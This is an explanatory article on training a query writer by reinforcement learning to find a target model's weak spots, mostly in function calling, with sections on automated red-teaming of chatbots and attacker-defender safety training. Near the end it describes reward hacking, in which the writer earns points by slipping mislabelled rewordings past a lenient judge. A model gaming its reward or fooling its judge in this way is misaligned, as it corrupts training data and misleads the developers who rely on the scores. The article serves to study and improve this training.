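# Adversarial Data Generation as a Zero-Sum Game: Training a Query Writer to Find a Target Model's Weak Spots

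## What does it mean to set a query writer against a target model?

Adversarial data generation trains a language model, the *target model*, on examples from a second model, the *query writer*, which learns to write queries the target gets wrong. The query writer receives a reward when the target fails one of its queries, and reinforcement learning uses that reward to make such queries more frequent. The target then trains on the queries it failed, the query writer starts again against the improved target, and the cycle repeats. Researchers have used the method to improve tool use and reasoning, and to make chatbots harder to talk into harmful answers.

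In tool use, for example, an assistant receives a user's request and a list of software tools with descriptions, and has to turn the request into a structured command that names a tool and fills in its parameters. "What will the weather be in Lyon on Friday?" should produce a call to the forecast tool, with Lyon and Friday's date filled in. "I'm in Lyon on Friday, should I pack a coat?" should produce the same call, but a small model may well pick the calendar tool or call nothing. The query writer, a second language model, sees the original request and the correct call, and rewords the request. It gains a point each time the rewording is still reasonable and the assistant gets the call wrong, and loses a point otherwise. Guo, Bo and colleagues trained a pair of models in roughly this way in *Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

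The original request is the *seed query*, and the model that decides whether a rewording is reasonable is the *judge model*. Safety papers mostly call the query writer the attacker and the target model the defender, while papers on mathematics or coding tend to call them the proposer or challenger and the solver.

### How a model learns from a reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. In reinforcement learning, a rule that maps what has happened so far to a distribution over the next action is a *policy*, so a language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. The probability that policy $\pi$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ is the product of the token probabilities:

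$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The query writer and the target are both policies in this sense. The target's prompt is a query, and its response is an answer. The query writer's prompt is an instruction that usually includes a seed query, and its response is a new query.

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues a model's training on pairs of a prompt $x$ and a correct response $\hat{y}$. It makes the correct responses more probable by adjusting the parameters to minimise $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(\hat{y}\mid x)]$. This suits the target, because a faithful rewording of a seed query has the same correct call as the seed, but it is a poor way to train the query writer, because nobody knows in advance which rewording will make this particular target fail.

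*Reinforcement learning* needs only a score for each response. The model samples a response, a reward function $R$ grades it, and training shifts the parameters to raise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$. A few lucky or unlucky samples can push the model far in a bad direction. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits each step. PPO takes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old policy that produced the sample. The objective is clipped so that once this ratio leaves a narrow band (0.8 to 1.2 in the best-performing setting), pushing it further out brings no gain. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, PPO with clipping averaged 0.82, while the same objective with neither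 clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

PPO normally trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect, so that a response earns credit only for beating the prediction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and grades each against the rest:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

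Suppose a query writer produces four rewordings of one seed and only one makes the assistant fail, so the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. The successful rewording gets an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.73, and the other three get about −0.58 each. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the writer would learn nothing from the group. Because the advantages depend on comparison within the group, GRPO often uses many more samples per prompt than PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out; *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

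Many training recipes also include a *KL penalty*, which keeps the model near its starting point. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the new model's own responses, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the new one produces text that the reference makes improbable. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

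Without the penalty, a query writer could drift away from ordinary language into gibberish that happens to score well. However, *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a larger $\beta$ makes the queries more varied but much less effective, because the writer has to stay close to a reference model that may be bad at finding failures. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty to each token, whereas *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which concerns mathematical reasoning with tools and has no query writer, omits it.

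### The game between the two models

A *zero-sum game* is a game in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Let $r(x,y)$ be the target's reward for giving answer $y$ to query $x$; the query writer's reward is then $-r(x,y)$. With $\pi_W$ for the writer and $\pi_T$ for the target, the game is

$$\min_{\pi_W}\;\max_{\pi_T}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_W,\;y\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

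Liu and colleagues state the objective of their safety training in this form, with rewards between −1 and 1. The inner maximum is the highest average reward the target can reach by adjusting to a fixed query writer. The outer minimum selects, from all possible query writers, the one that leaves even a fully adjusted target with the lowest reward. The objective uses an expectation because both models sample their output at random. *MAGIC* (2026), another safety system, describes the exchange as a sequential game in which the writer moves first and the target answers the query it receives. The target's strategy is therefore a rule for answering any query, and the writer's is a distribution over queries.

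A small invented example shows what a solution looks like. Suppose the target is an assistant too small to master both terse and rambling requests. After training on terse requests, it gets 90% of those right and 50% of the rambling ones, and after training on rambling requests the figures are reversed. If the writer produces only terse requests, the target can specialise in them and score 90%. If the writer mixes the two kinds evenly, the target scores 70% whichever way it specialises, and any other mixture would let it score higher. The target can also guarantee a score of 70% against every possible writer by choosing between its two specialised versions at random, with equal probability, for each request.

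That pair of even mixtures is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many basic strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise. He also noted that in a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs. This common payoff is the *value* of the game, here 70%. John von Neumann had shown in 1928 that in such games it makes no difference which player commits first. This result depends on randomising, because without it a writer that commits first concedes 90% in the example, while a target that commits first gets only 50%.

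The value of the game depends on what the target can learn. If some setting of its parameters answered every reasonable query correctly, the value would be a perfect score, and the writer would find no weak spots at equilibrium. This is the hope behind the method, but the existence of such an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that two neural networks will reach it by gradient steps.

"Zero-sum" also fits real systems a little loosely, because most add other terms to the opposed payoffs at the core of the reward. In the reward scheme of Guo and colleagues, the target gets +1 for a correct call and −1 for a wrong one, and the writer gets the opposite if its rewording is valid. If the rewording is invalid, the writer gets −1 whatever the target does, so the writer can lose without the target gaining. Similarly, a KL penalty on either model lowers that model's reward without raising the other's.

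### Testing a model, making a data set, or running a loop

People train query writers for different purposes, and the difference lies in which model learns, and how often.

A query writer can be used simply to test a target model that stays fixed. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) tests a chatbot of 280 billion parameters this way. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.) An untrained writer with a one-line prompt first generated half a million questions, and a classifier judged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive. After reinforcement learning, the writer's questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. That rate depends on the writer as much as on the chatbot, so it does not show how often the chatbot gives offensive replies in ordinary use. In terms of the min-max objective, this kind of test performs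 only the minimisation, against one frozen $\pi_T$.

A developer can also collect the failures and train the target on them once. This helps with those failures, but its effect on other queries is harder to know. Suppose the invented assistant has specialised in rambling requests. A query writer trained against it will learn to write terse ones, and a round of training on those raises the assistant's accuracy on terse requests from 50% to 90%. The assistant looks much better when tested on the collected batch, but a new query writer would bring its accuracy back down to 50% by writing rambling requests, which it now handles worse than before.

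The subject here is the repeated loop, in which both models keep learning. The query writer searches the updated target for its current weak spots, and the target trains on what the writer finds. Repeating this exposes the problem that a single batch hides, but it doesn't guarantee progress. In the example above, two models that react only to each other's latest move could swap specialities forever. A project may use more than one of these arrangements. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains its attacker against a frozen defender, both as a test in its own right and as preparation, and then trains the two models in turns, switching after a fixed number of steps.

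### Where the idea comes from

The method builds on two lines of work from 2014. One was on *adversarial examples*, inputs with small edits that make a model's output wrong. In text, these edits were often unreadable or looked arbitrary, such as a change to one seemingly random character, so people could learn little from them about how a model would fail with real users.

The other was the generative adversarial network (GAN). Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator $G$, which turns random noise $z$ into imitations of real data, against a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a sample $s$ is real:

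$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{data}}[\log D(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They alternated $k$ updates of the discriminator with one of the generator, using $k=1$ in the experiments. They proved that if $G$ and $D$ can be any functions, the solution is a generator that reproduces the data exactly and a discriminator that outputs one half everywhere. The later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) cautions that the convergence results depend on convexity and do not apply to deep networks updated through their parameters.

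Setting a query writer against a target model uses the min-max objective and alternating training of a GAN, but for a different purpose. A GAN is trained to produce a good generator, whereas the query writer is trained to help improve the target. The query writer can also learn from just a score for the target's answer, without the gradients that a GAN's generator receives through the discriminator. It can therefore work against a model whose internals nobody can inspect.

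*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a similar idea for reward models, which are networks that learn from human feedback how to score an agent's behaviour. Because an agent may learn to exploit the reward model, the paper suggests training agents specifically to find its weaknesses. A person would review the failures and add them to the feedback data. The paper also warns that even if this worked, it might push the amount of data required "beyond affordable limits".

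Four years later, Perez and colleagues used language models to do the searching. With the weakest KL penalty they tried, a writer trained with reinforcement learning found one thing that worked and repeated it, so 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" This problem has recurred with the method since. A stronger penalty produced questions about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries. Perez and colleagues didn't train the chatbot itself, but they suggested training writer and target jointly, as in a GAN, and expected that repeatedly finding and fixing failures might make the target much more robust.

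Others took up the suggestion fairly soon. Guo and colleagues list two safety systems, GPO (2024) and DuoGuard (2025), that train an attacker and a defender against each other. A position paper by Huang, Wang and colleagues, *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024), proposed a general scheme for aligning models too capable for people to supervise directly. Its attacker, learner and critic correspond closely to the query writer, the target and the judge. Liu and colleagues had a single model play both attacker and defender, while Guo and colleagues trained two separate models in turn.

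## How does one round of training work?

The tool-use system built by Guo and colleagues at Tongji University and ByteDance is a good example of the loop because it consists of three language models and uses rewards of +1 and −1. In each of their two rounds, the writer first trained against a frozen target, and then the target trained on the results.

Suppose the seed query is the earlier weather request, "What will the weather be in Lyon on Friday?", and a human annotator has paired it with the correct call, `get_forecast(city="Lyon", day="Friday")`. The assistant could also have chosen a calendar tool or a train search.

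### Starting from a seed

Rewriting a seed request lets the writer keep the seed's call as the correct answer, whereas a writer that invents requests has to supply the answers too. Rewriting also helps keep the requests realistic. Guo and colleagues began with about 1,700 requests that people had annotated by hand for real tools, and a rewording of one of these is more likely to resemble something a user would type than a request a model invents. The developer can also steer the training by choosing the seeds, for instance by starting with requests that need only one call.

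*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) takes the other route and has its generator write the request, the list of available tools and the correct call, all without human examples. The generator's reward therefore includes checks that the call uses a listed tool, fills in every required parameter, and contains only argument values that appear in the request. In each round, the trained generator writes 10,000 tasks, and *Tool-R0* keeps 2,000 of them.

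A middle way is to choose the function call first and then have a model write a request to match. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) uses this order because it made the requests match the calls better. Rewriting a seed follows the same order, except that the call comes from a person.

Rewriting limits the writer to finding weak spots near the seeds. If no seed asks the assistant to cancel a booking, rewording is unlikely to reveal that the assistant can't.

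### The writer's turn

The writer starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. It reads the Lyon seed and samples a rewording, such as "I'm in Lyon on Friday, should I pack a coat?" The judge, the larger model Qwen3-32B, then applies a validity gate with two checks. The tool-name check tests whether the rewording still calls for the same tool as the seed. If it does, the judge moves on to the meaning check and reasons about whether the rewording preserves what the user originally wanted. The frozen target answers the rewording, and the training program compares its tool call with the seed's.

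Write $x'$ for the rewording, $y$ for the target's call and $\hat{y}$ for the seed's correct call, and let $V(x')$ be 1 if the rewording passes both checks and 0 otherwise. The target's reward is

$$R_T(x',y)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } y=\hat{y},\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the writer's is

$$R_W(x',y)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } V(x')=1 \text{ and } y\neq\hat{y},\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

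The table works through the four possible outcomes with invented rewordings of the Lyon request.

| Rewording | Judge's verdict | Target's call | Writer | Target | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What's Friday's forecast for Lyon?" | valid | forecast for Lyon on Friday (right) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| "I'm in Lyon on Friday, should I pack a coat?" | valid | new calendar entry (wrong) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| "What will the weather be in Lyon on Friday, and who won the 1998 World Cup?" | invalid, adds a question | forecast for Lyon on Friday (matches the seed) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
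| "Find me a train to Lyon on Friday." | invalid, needs another tool | train search (does not match the seed) | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The game is reliably zero-sum only when the query is valid. When a query is invalid, the payoffs cancel if the target's call matches the seed's, but otherwise both players lose. The last row also wrongly penalizes the target for a sensible call, because the only reference answer belongs to a different request from the one it received. Such queries have to stay out of the target's training data.

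The reward is lenient towards invalid rewordings, because an invalid rewording scores the same as a valid one that the target answers correctly. If a share $v$ of the writer's output is valid and the target fails on a share $f$ of that, the writer's average reward is $2vf-1$. A writer whose rewordings are 90% valid, with the target failing on 20% of those, averages −0.64. A writer with 50% valid and a 60% failure rate averages −0.40, so training favours the second writer even though it produces more invalid rewordings. These mostly waste computation as long as the judge catches them, but the judge has to check a great many of them.

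A strict gate can leave a new writer with too few rewards to learn from. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Hallucination-R1*, where a similar writer rewords factual questions and earns no reward if it changes the meaning. They trained the writer in two stages. In the first, they rewarded it only for preserving the meaning and varying the wording. In the second, they also rewarded it for causing the target to make mistakes. They tested a writer with 3 billion parameters on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. According to their judge model, it kept the meaning in 65% of its rewordings before training, 80% after the first stage and 87% after the second. Guo and colleagues use the full reward from the start, though with a larger writer.

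Yu and colleagues also trained their writer only on the roughly 7,000 questions that the target had answered correctly in the original wording. They turned off random sampling in the target, so that a wrong answer could only come from the change of wording. Guo and colleagues describe no such filter. Without one, the writer can earn +1 by returning an almost unchanged copy of a request that the target already gets wrong. The target may still benefit from training on that request, but the writer learns nothing about which rewordings cause errors.

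Once the rewards for a batch are in, PPO updates the writer, and the next batch begins.

### Keeping the writer varied, and stopping it in time

These rewards don't discourage the writer from repeating itself. If the coat question works for Lyon, it will probably work for every other weather seed too, and the data set could fill up with questions about coats. Perez and colleagues' writer overused the word "invisible" in the same way.

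Guo and colleagues therefore add a term based on sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model calculates from a sentence, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For a batch of $B$ rewordings with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_B$, a simple diversity term subtracts the average similarity over all pairs:

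$$J_W=\mathbb{E}[R_W]-\alpha\,\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}.$$

Guo and colleagues set their weight $\alpha$ to 0.05 and use a multilingual embedding model because their queries are in Chinese and English. In the simple form above, a weight of 0.05 has little effect. Cutting the average similarity from 0.9 to 0.5 would gain the writer 0.02, the same as it gains when one more rewording in a hundred succeeds. A writer with a reliable trick would therefore move away from it very little.

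Yu and colleagues push much harder for variety. For each question, they sample a group of rewordings, discard those that change the meaning, and rank the rest by how much they differ from one another in wording and in embedding. Each remaining rewording earns 1 for keeping the meaning, plus a bonus between 0 and 1 based on its rank, so variety can count as much as faithfulness. The discarding has to come before the ranking because gibberish would otherwise rank highest.

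The other safeguard is early stopping, which ends a training run when a monitored quantity crosses a threshold, instead of waiting for the reward to stop rising. Guo and colleagues use a threshold of 0.2, which they chose empirically, as they did the diversity weight. A writer that trains for too long against a frozen target is likely to settle on a few tricks, and after the first several versions of the coat question, more of them add little to the data set. Stopping early also gives the writer less time to discover what the judge will wrongly accept.

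### Which queries does the target train on?

The loop collects failures while the writer is still learning. When the coat question succeeds, it is added to the data set, labelled with the seed's call. This avoids a separate pass of writing queries after training, and it keeps the cruder early successes as well as the more polished later ones. The target doesn't change during this phase, so every query in the data set caused the same model to fail. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz et al.) instead freezes the generator after training and then uses it to produce the tasks, so they all reflect the generator's final state.

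Algorithm 1 of Guo and colleagues appears to contain a mistake at this step. Directly after the writer's reward, it collects "the rewritten queries with negative rewards", but the writer's reward for a successful attack is +1. Their text describes collecting the target's failures, which is what the method needs.

The two readings of "negative" would keep very different queries. In an invented batch of 100 rewordings, 70 are valid, and the target gets 20 of those wrong. The other 30 are invalid, and the target fails to match the seed's call on 24 of them. If "negative" refers to the writer's reward, the loop keeps 80 queries: the 50 valid ones that the target answers correctly and all 30 invalid ones. It discards the 20 successful attacks. If "negative" refers to the target's reward, the loop keeps 44 queries, including the 20 real failures, but more than half are invalid. To keep only those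 20, the loop needs both the target's reward and the judge's verdict.

The literal reading would defeat the system's purpose, so it is almost certainly an error in the write-up. But anyone who rebuilt the system from the pseudocode alone would train the target on the wrong data. The experimental section doesn't fully clear this up. In each round, Guo and colleagues randomly drew about 5,100 of the writer's rewordings to match the size of a comparison set, and they don't mention failures when describing this step.

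### The target's turn

The target's training set combines the sampled rewordings with the original seeds. In the first round, it has roughly 6,800 examples, a quarter of which are seeds. Including the seeds is sensible because a model trained only on awkward requests might get worse at plain ones.

Guo and colleagues tried three ways of training the target. *Full fine-tuning* updates all the model's parameters through supervised learning. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a $d \times d$ weight matrix $W$ with $W+BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$ for a small $r$. With $d=1{,}000$ and $r=8$, training adjusts 16,000 numbers per matrix instead of a million, which limits how much the model can change. In *reinforcement learning*, the target samples its own calls for each query, receives the reward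 $R_T$, and learns through PPO, as the writer did.

These methods respond differently to a wrong label. Supervised training makes the labelled call more probable whether or not it is right. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce calls that the target produces itself. If the label is so far off that the target never produces it, every sample gets −1, PPO soon predicts −1 for that query, and the query then barely changes the model. This partly protects reinforcement learning from the worst labels, but much less from plausible ones, which the target may sometimes produce. Full fine-tuning was the least stable of the three methods in the experiments. Guo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model fits its training examples too closely, though wrong labels could also have contributed.

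In the second round, the target has already been trained on coat questions, so the writer has to find another weakness. Guo and colleagues also move from requests that need one call to harder ones that need several. They add 300 examples from a public data set, xlam-function-calling-60k, all of the *parallel* type, in which one request needs several calls and none depends on another's result, such as "What will the weather be in Lyon on Friday and in Turin on Saturday?" This order is meant to let the target learn simple requests before it meets complicated ones. However, the two rounds are hard to compare because the target, the writer's experience and the kinds of seed all change at once.

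### When the old answer no longer fits

The largest weakness of the design is its assumption that the seed's call remains the correct label for every rewording that passes the judge. The tool-name check can't catch a rewording that changes the call's arguments. Suppose the seed asks about Friday and the writer produces "I'm in Lyon from Saturday, should I pack a coat?" This still needs the forecast tool, so it passes that check. If the meaning check misses the change of day, the target loses a point for correctly calling the forecast for Saturday, because the label still has Friday. The writer gains a point for its mistake, and the query enters the data set with the Friday label, which trains the target to give the wrong day.

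Rewordings that leave out information may be worse. "Should I pack a coat on Friday?" also needs the forecast tool, but it no longer names a city, so the assistant should ask which one. Greenstein and colleagues create such incomplete requests on purpose and label them as cases where the model should make no call. If the request kept the seed's label, it would teach the target to guess Lyon. Parallel requests leave even more room for such errors. If a rewording swaps the days for Lyon and Turin, both calls still go to the forecast tool, so comparing tool names can't detect the change.

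Rewording a request can cause correct answers to be marked wrong, even when its meaning stays the same. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) had a language model rephrase 200 requests from the widely used Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) benchmark. They read 50 of the rephrasings and found no change of meaning. But when they scored models' responses to the new requests against the old answers, accuracy fell for every model, from 96.5% to 82.5% for Llama 3.1-70B. In one case, "Miami,Florida" in the original request became "Miami,FL" in the rephrased one. Models filled in "Miami, FL" as the location, and the benchmark marked this wrong because it accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". Between 70% and 90% of the errors were mismatches in argument values like this one, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attributed most of the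 failures to the scoring.

Their rephrasings came from a model that wasn't rewarded for making the target fail, as a query writer is. If the query writer's reward depended on exact matches, it could score easily by abbreviating place names, and the target would then spend its training learning to spell out names like "Florida".

Collecting only failures concentrates the bad labels. Suppose that 5% of the rewordings that pass the judge have a label that no longer fits, and that the target is always marked wrong on these. If the target also fails on half of the properly labelled rewordings, about 10% of the collected failures have bad labels. When the target improves and fails on only 10% of the properly labelled ones, the share of bad labels rises to 34%. At a 5% failure rate, it is slightly over half. The share rises because the target makes fewer real mistakes for the loop to collect, while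 the judge's accuracy stays the same.

When real weak spots are rare, the writer can earn points more reliably by getting a changed request past the judge. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Guo and colleagues report something similar with Qwen3-8B, the strongest target they tried, which did slightly worse on the benchmark after training than before. They say a capable target increases the proportion of low-quality rewordings that exploit the reward, and needs a stricter judge.

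A great deal therefore depends on the meaning check. Yu and colleagues provide the best evidence here on how reliable such a check is, although for factual questions. Three judge models rated 84% to 87% of their trained writer's rewordings as keeping the meaning. Human annotators, who looked at rewordings of 100 of the questions, put the figure at 83%. This is reassuring about the overall rate, but two judges can agree on a rate and disagree about which rewordings are bad, and the contents of the data set depend on the individual verdicts. The instructions for Yu and colleagues' judge also list times, places and numbers among the things a rewording must not change, and in tool use these are often the arguments.

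Bad labels can lower the trained model's accuracy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, deliberately corrupted a set of function-calling examples built from xlam-function-calling-60k, the data set that supplied the extra seeds for Guo and colleagues' second round. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 70.45% on held-out requests after training on 16,000 random examples from the corrupted set, and 81.65% after training on a clean selection of the same size. On BFCL, the scores were 55.18% and 60.23%. Wrong labels account for only part of the gap, because the corruption also affected the tool descriptions and the clean selection had its duplicates removed. But the errors were random, whereas a query writer learns to produce errors that its judge misses.

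Several groups have used stricter checks that could help. *Tool-R0* requires argument values to appear in the request, which would flag both the missing city and the change to Saturday. But this rule would also count against "I'm in Lyon the day before Saturday", a fair request with the kind of indirect wording a writer should be trying. *Tool-R0* also samples several answers from the solver and keeps only tasks on which these consistently agree with the generator's own answer. This is a reasonable way to remove bad labels when the aim is a set of solvable tasks, but in a loop that searches for failures, it would tend to remove the hardest valid queries along with the mislabelled ones.

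The label can also be repaired. *FunReason* (2025) includes a prompt telling a judge model to check the tool names and argument values in a reference call and write a corrected call if they are wrong. For the Saturday request, the judge could replace Friday with Saturday and turn a harmful example into a useful one. But the label would then come from a model, and the human label was a main reason for starting from seeds.

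A simpler change to Guo and colleagues' system would be to have the judge answer each rewording itself and compare its whole call, including the arguments, with the seed's. The judge would accept equivalents such as "Miami, FL" and keep a rewording out of the data set if the two calls differed. This would catch most of the examples above and would require one extra answer per query. It would also discard any valid request that the judge gets wrong, so the target could never train on a weakness it shares with the judge.

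## What does a trained query writer add to static or hand-built data?

With static data, the developer fixes the distribution of queries before the target starts to learn. If the target masters terse requests halfway through, the data goes on supplying them in the same proportion as before. A trained query writer makes the distribution depend on what the target currently gets wrong. Write $\pi_{T,k}$ for the target at the start of round $k$. The queries for that round come from a writer trained to approximate

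$$\pi_{W,k}=\arg\max_{\pi_W}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_W}\big[R_W(x;\pi_{T,k})\big],$$

so when the target changes, the data changes too.

Training a writer isn't the only way to get this dependence. A developer could also sample queries from an untrained model, run the target on them and keep the ones it fails. In an idealised case, the two methods yield the same mixture of queries. Suppose the target is frozen, each query has a fixed reward $R(x)$, and the writer trains with a KL penalty that has the untrained model as its reference. The best possible writer is then

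$$\pi^*(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

Ideally, training multiplies the probability of every query with reward +1 by the same factor, so these queries keep their proportions to one another. If 4% of the untrained model's queries succeed and $\beta=0.5$, about 69% of the trained writer's do. The developer then needs about 1.4 samples per success instead of 25, but gets the same kinds of success as filtering would produce. In practice, the writer may end up repeating a few tricks, or it may reach queries too rare to find by sampling. Only experiments can show whether a trained writer adds more than sampling methods that use less compute.

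### Four sources of queries

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Labels | When it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the queries | High for every query | Realistic, but limited to what the writers think of | Usually the best | Once the target has mastered them |
| An untrained model samples them | Low | The model's habitual phrasings | Copied from seeds or written by a model | Once the target has mastered them |
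| The developer filters a fixed pool for hard items | One pass of the target over the pool | Nothing outside the pool | Wrong labels pile up among the "hard" items | When the pool runs out of hard items |
| A writer trains once against a frozen target | A training run, with many calls to the target and judge | That target's weak spots, mostly near the seeds | Exposed to errors the judge misses | Once the target has trained on the batch |

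Hand annotation can be so expensive that data sets stay tiny. In argument mining, a model marks the claims and premises in a text and how they relate. One standard data set, AAEC, has only 289 training essays, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*.

A trained writer saves this labour but needs a lot of computation, because the target must answer queries throughout the writer's training. *Tool-R0* samples eight answers to estimate how hard one task is. If GRPO also samples eight tasks per prompt, the target must produce 64 answers for one prompt. *Dr. Zero* (2026), a paper on search agents, calls this impractical when every answer takes several rounds of tool use. Guo and colleagues need only one answer from the target per rewording, plus the judge's checks. Even so, they trained the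 writer on eight GPUs, while the smallest target needed four.

Filtering a pool takes much less compute, and Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy it loses in *LoopTool*, another tool-use system. After each round of training, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model reads the target's failures and writes new requests that pose similar difficulties. On BFCL, the target scored 73.00% after the second round and 74.34% after the third. When they instead used existing requests that the target had answered correctly but with little confidence, it scored 72.50% and 73.28%, so writing new requests gained between 0.5 and 1.1 points over filtering.

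Label checking made a larger difference. When the target's call disagrees with the label, *LoopTool* has a judge compare the two and replaces the label if the target's call is better. Without this check, accuracy was 1.7 points lower in both rounds. In the second round, that drop removed nearly all the improvement over the first round's 71.20%.

*LoopTool* also shows that static data becomes less useful as training continues. A target that trained for the same number of steps on the original data stopped improving by the second round and got worse after the third. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) shows a larger effect in small classifiers. It trained one set on examples altered to fool an earlier, frozen model, and another on attacks generated afresh throughout training. When new attacks targeted the finished logistic regression models, the attack success rate at the strongest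 setting reported was 46.80% after static training and 2.37% after training on fresh attacks. These attacks are small numerical changes computed for one particular model, so they probably become outdated much faster than reworded requests do.

### The function-calling comparison

Guo and colleagues ran the most direct test of a trained writer in tool use. In each round, they drew about 5,100 rewordings of the seeds from the trained writer. An untrained language model, which they don't name, also produced about 5,100 rewordings of the same seeds. They then trained one copy of the target on each set, together with the seeds. The table gives overall BFCL accuracy, in percent, for targets trained by reinforcement learning.

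| Target | Before training | Untrained writer, round 1 | Untrained writer, round 2 | Trained writer, round 1 | Trained writer, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.27 | 41.23 | 42.60 | 39.09 | 44.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.82 | 42.35 | 47.26 | 38.74 | 49.87 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.18 | 44.24 | 50.96 | 51.51 | 52.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.64 | 53.74 | 52.96 | 46.15 | 52.89 |

After two rounds, the three smaller targets score 1.6 to 2.6 points higher with the trained writer's data than with ordinary rewordings, and the largest scores about the same with either. Ordinary rewordings provide most of the improvement for the two smallest targets, including 3.33 of the 4.94 points the 0.6B model gains. The 4B model is the only target that loses points with ordinary rewordings but gains with the trained writer's data, and its gain is 0.7 points.

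The paper concludes that the method improves robustness and generalisation, but its conclusion does not mention several unfavourable results. The 8B model ended 2.75 points below where it started. After the first round, all four targets trained on the trained writer's data were below their starting accuracy, and the 8B model had lost 9.5 points. Three of the four also scored lower than their counterparts trained on ordinary rewordings, so an experiment that stopped there would have favoured the untrained writer.

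Guo and colleagues attribute the early drop to target models that had not fully fitted the new data, and they take the recovery as evidence for training in several stages. But the second round also added the 300 parallel seeds, which may explain part of the recovery. The pattern also depends on the training method, since the 0.6B model trained with LoRA did better after the first round (41.77%) than after the second (39.41%).

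Full fine-tuning lowered the 0.6B model's score from 39.27% to 34.94% with the trained writer's data and 33.59% with ordinary rewordings. Even under reinforcement learning, its score for recognising irrelevant requests, where it should make no call because none of its tools fits, fell from 90.35% to 75.09%. Guo and colleagues attribute the high original score to the model's tendency to reject a wide range of requests. That is plausible, since its score on the opposite test, where a tool does fit, rose from 66.67% to 77.78%. But every score they report on that test is a multiple of one eighteenth, so it seems to have only 18 questions, which would make the rise just two more correct answers. Ordinary rewordings lowered the irrelevance score further, to 72.36%, so the drop isn't specific to the trained writer's data.

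Guo and colleagues attribute the weak result at 8B to reward hacking, a judge that was too lenient for such a capable target, and a 7B writer that may be too small to challenge it. These explanations may all be true, but they only concern the trained writer, and ordinary rewordings lowered the 8B model's accuracy by almost as much (2.68 points). A cause common to both sets seems more likely, such as labels that no longer fit after rewording, or seeds too narrow to teach a capable model much. The 8B model did have room to improve, since *LoopTool* raised it from 66.34% to 74.93% on BFCL with an untrained writer and Qwen3-32B as judge, though with far more seed data and different test settings.

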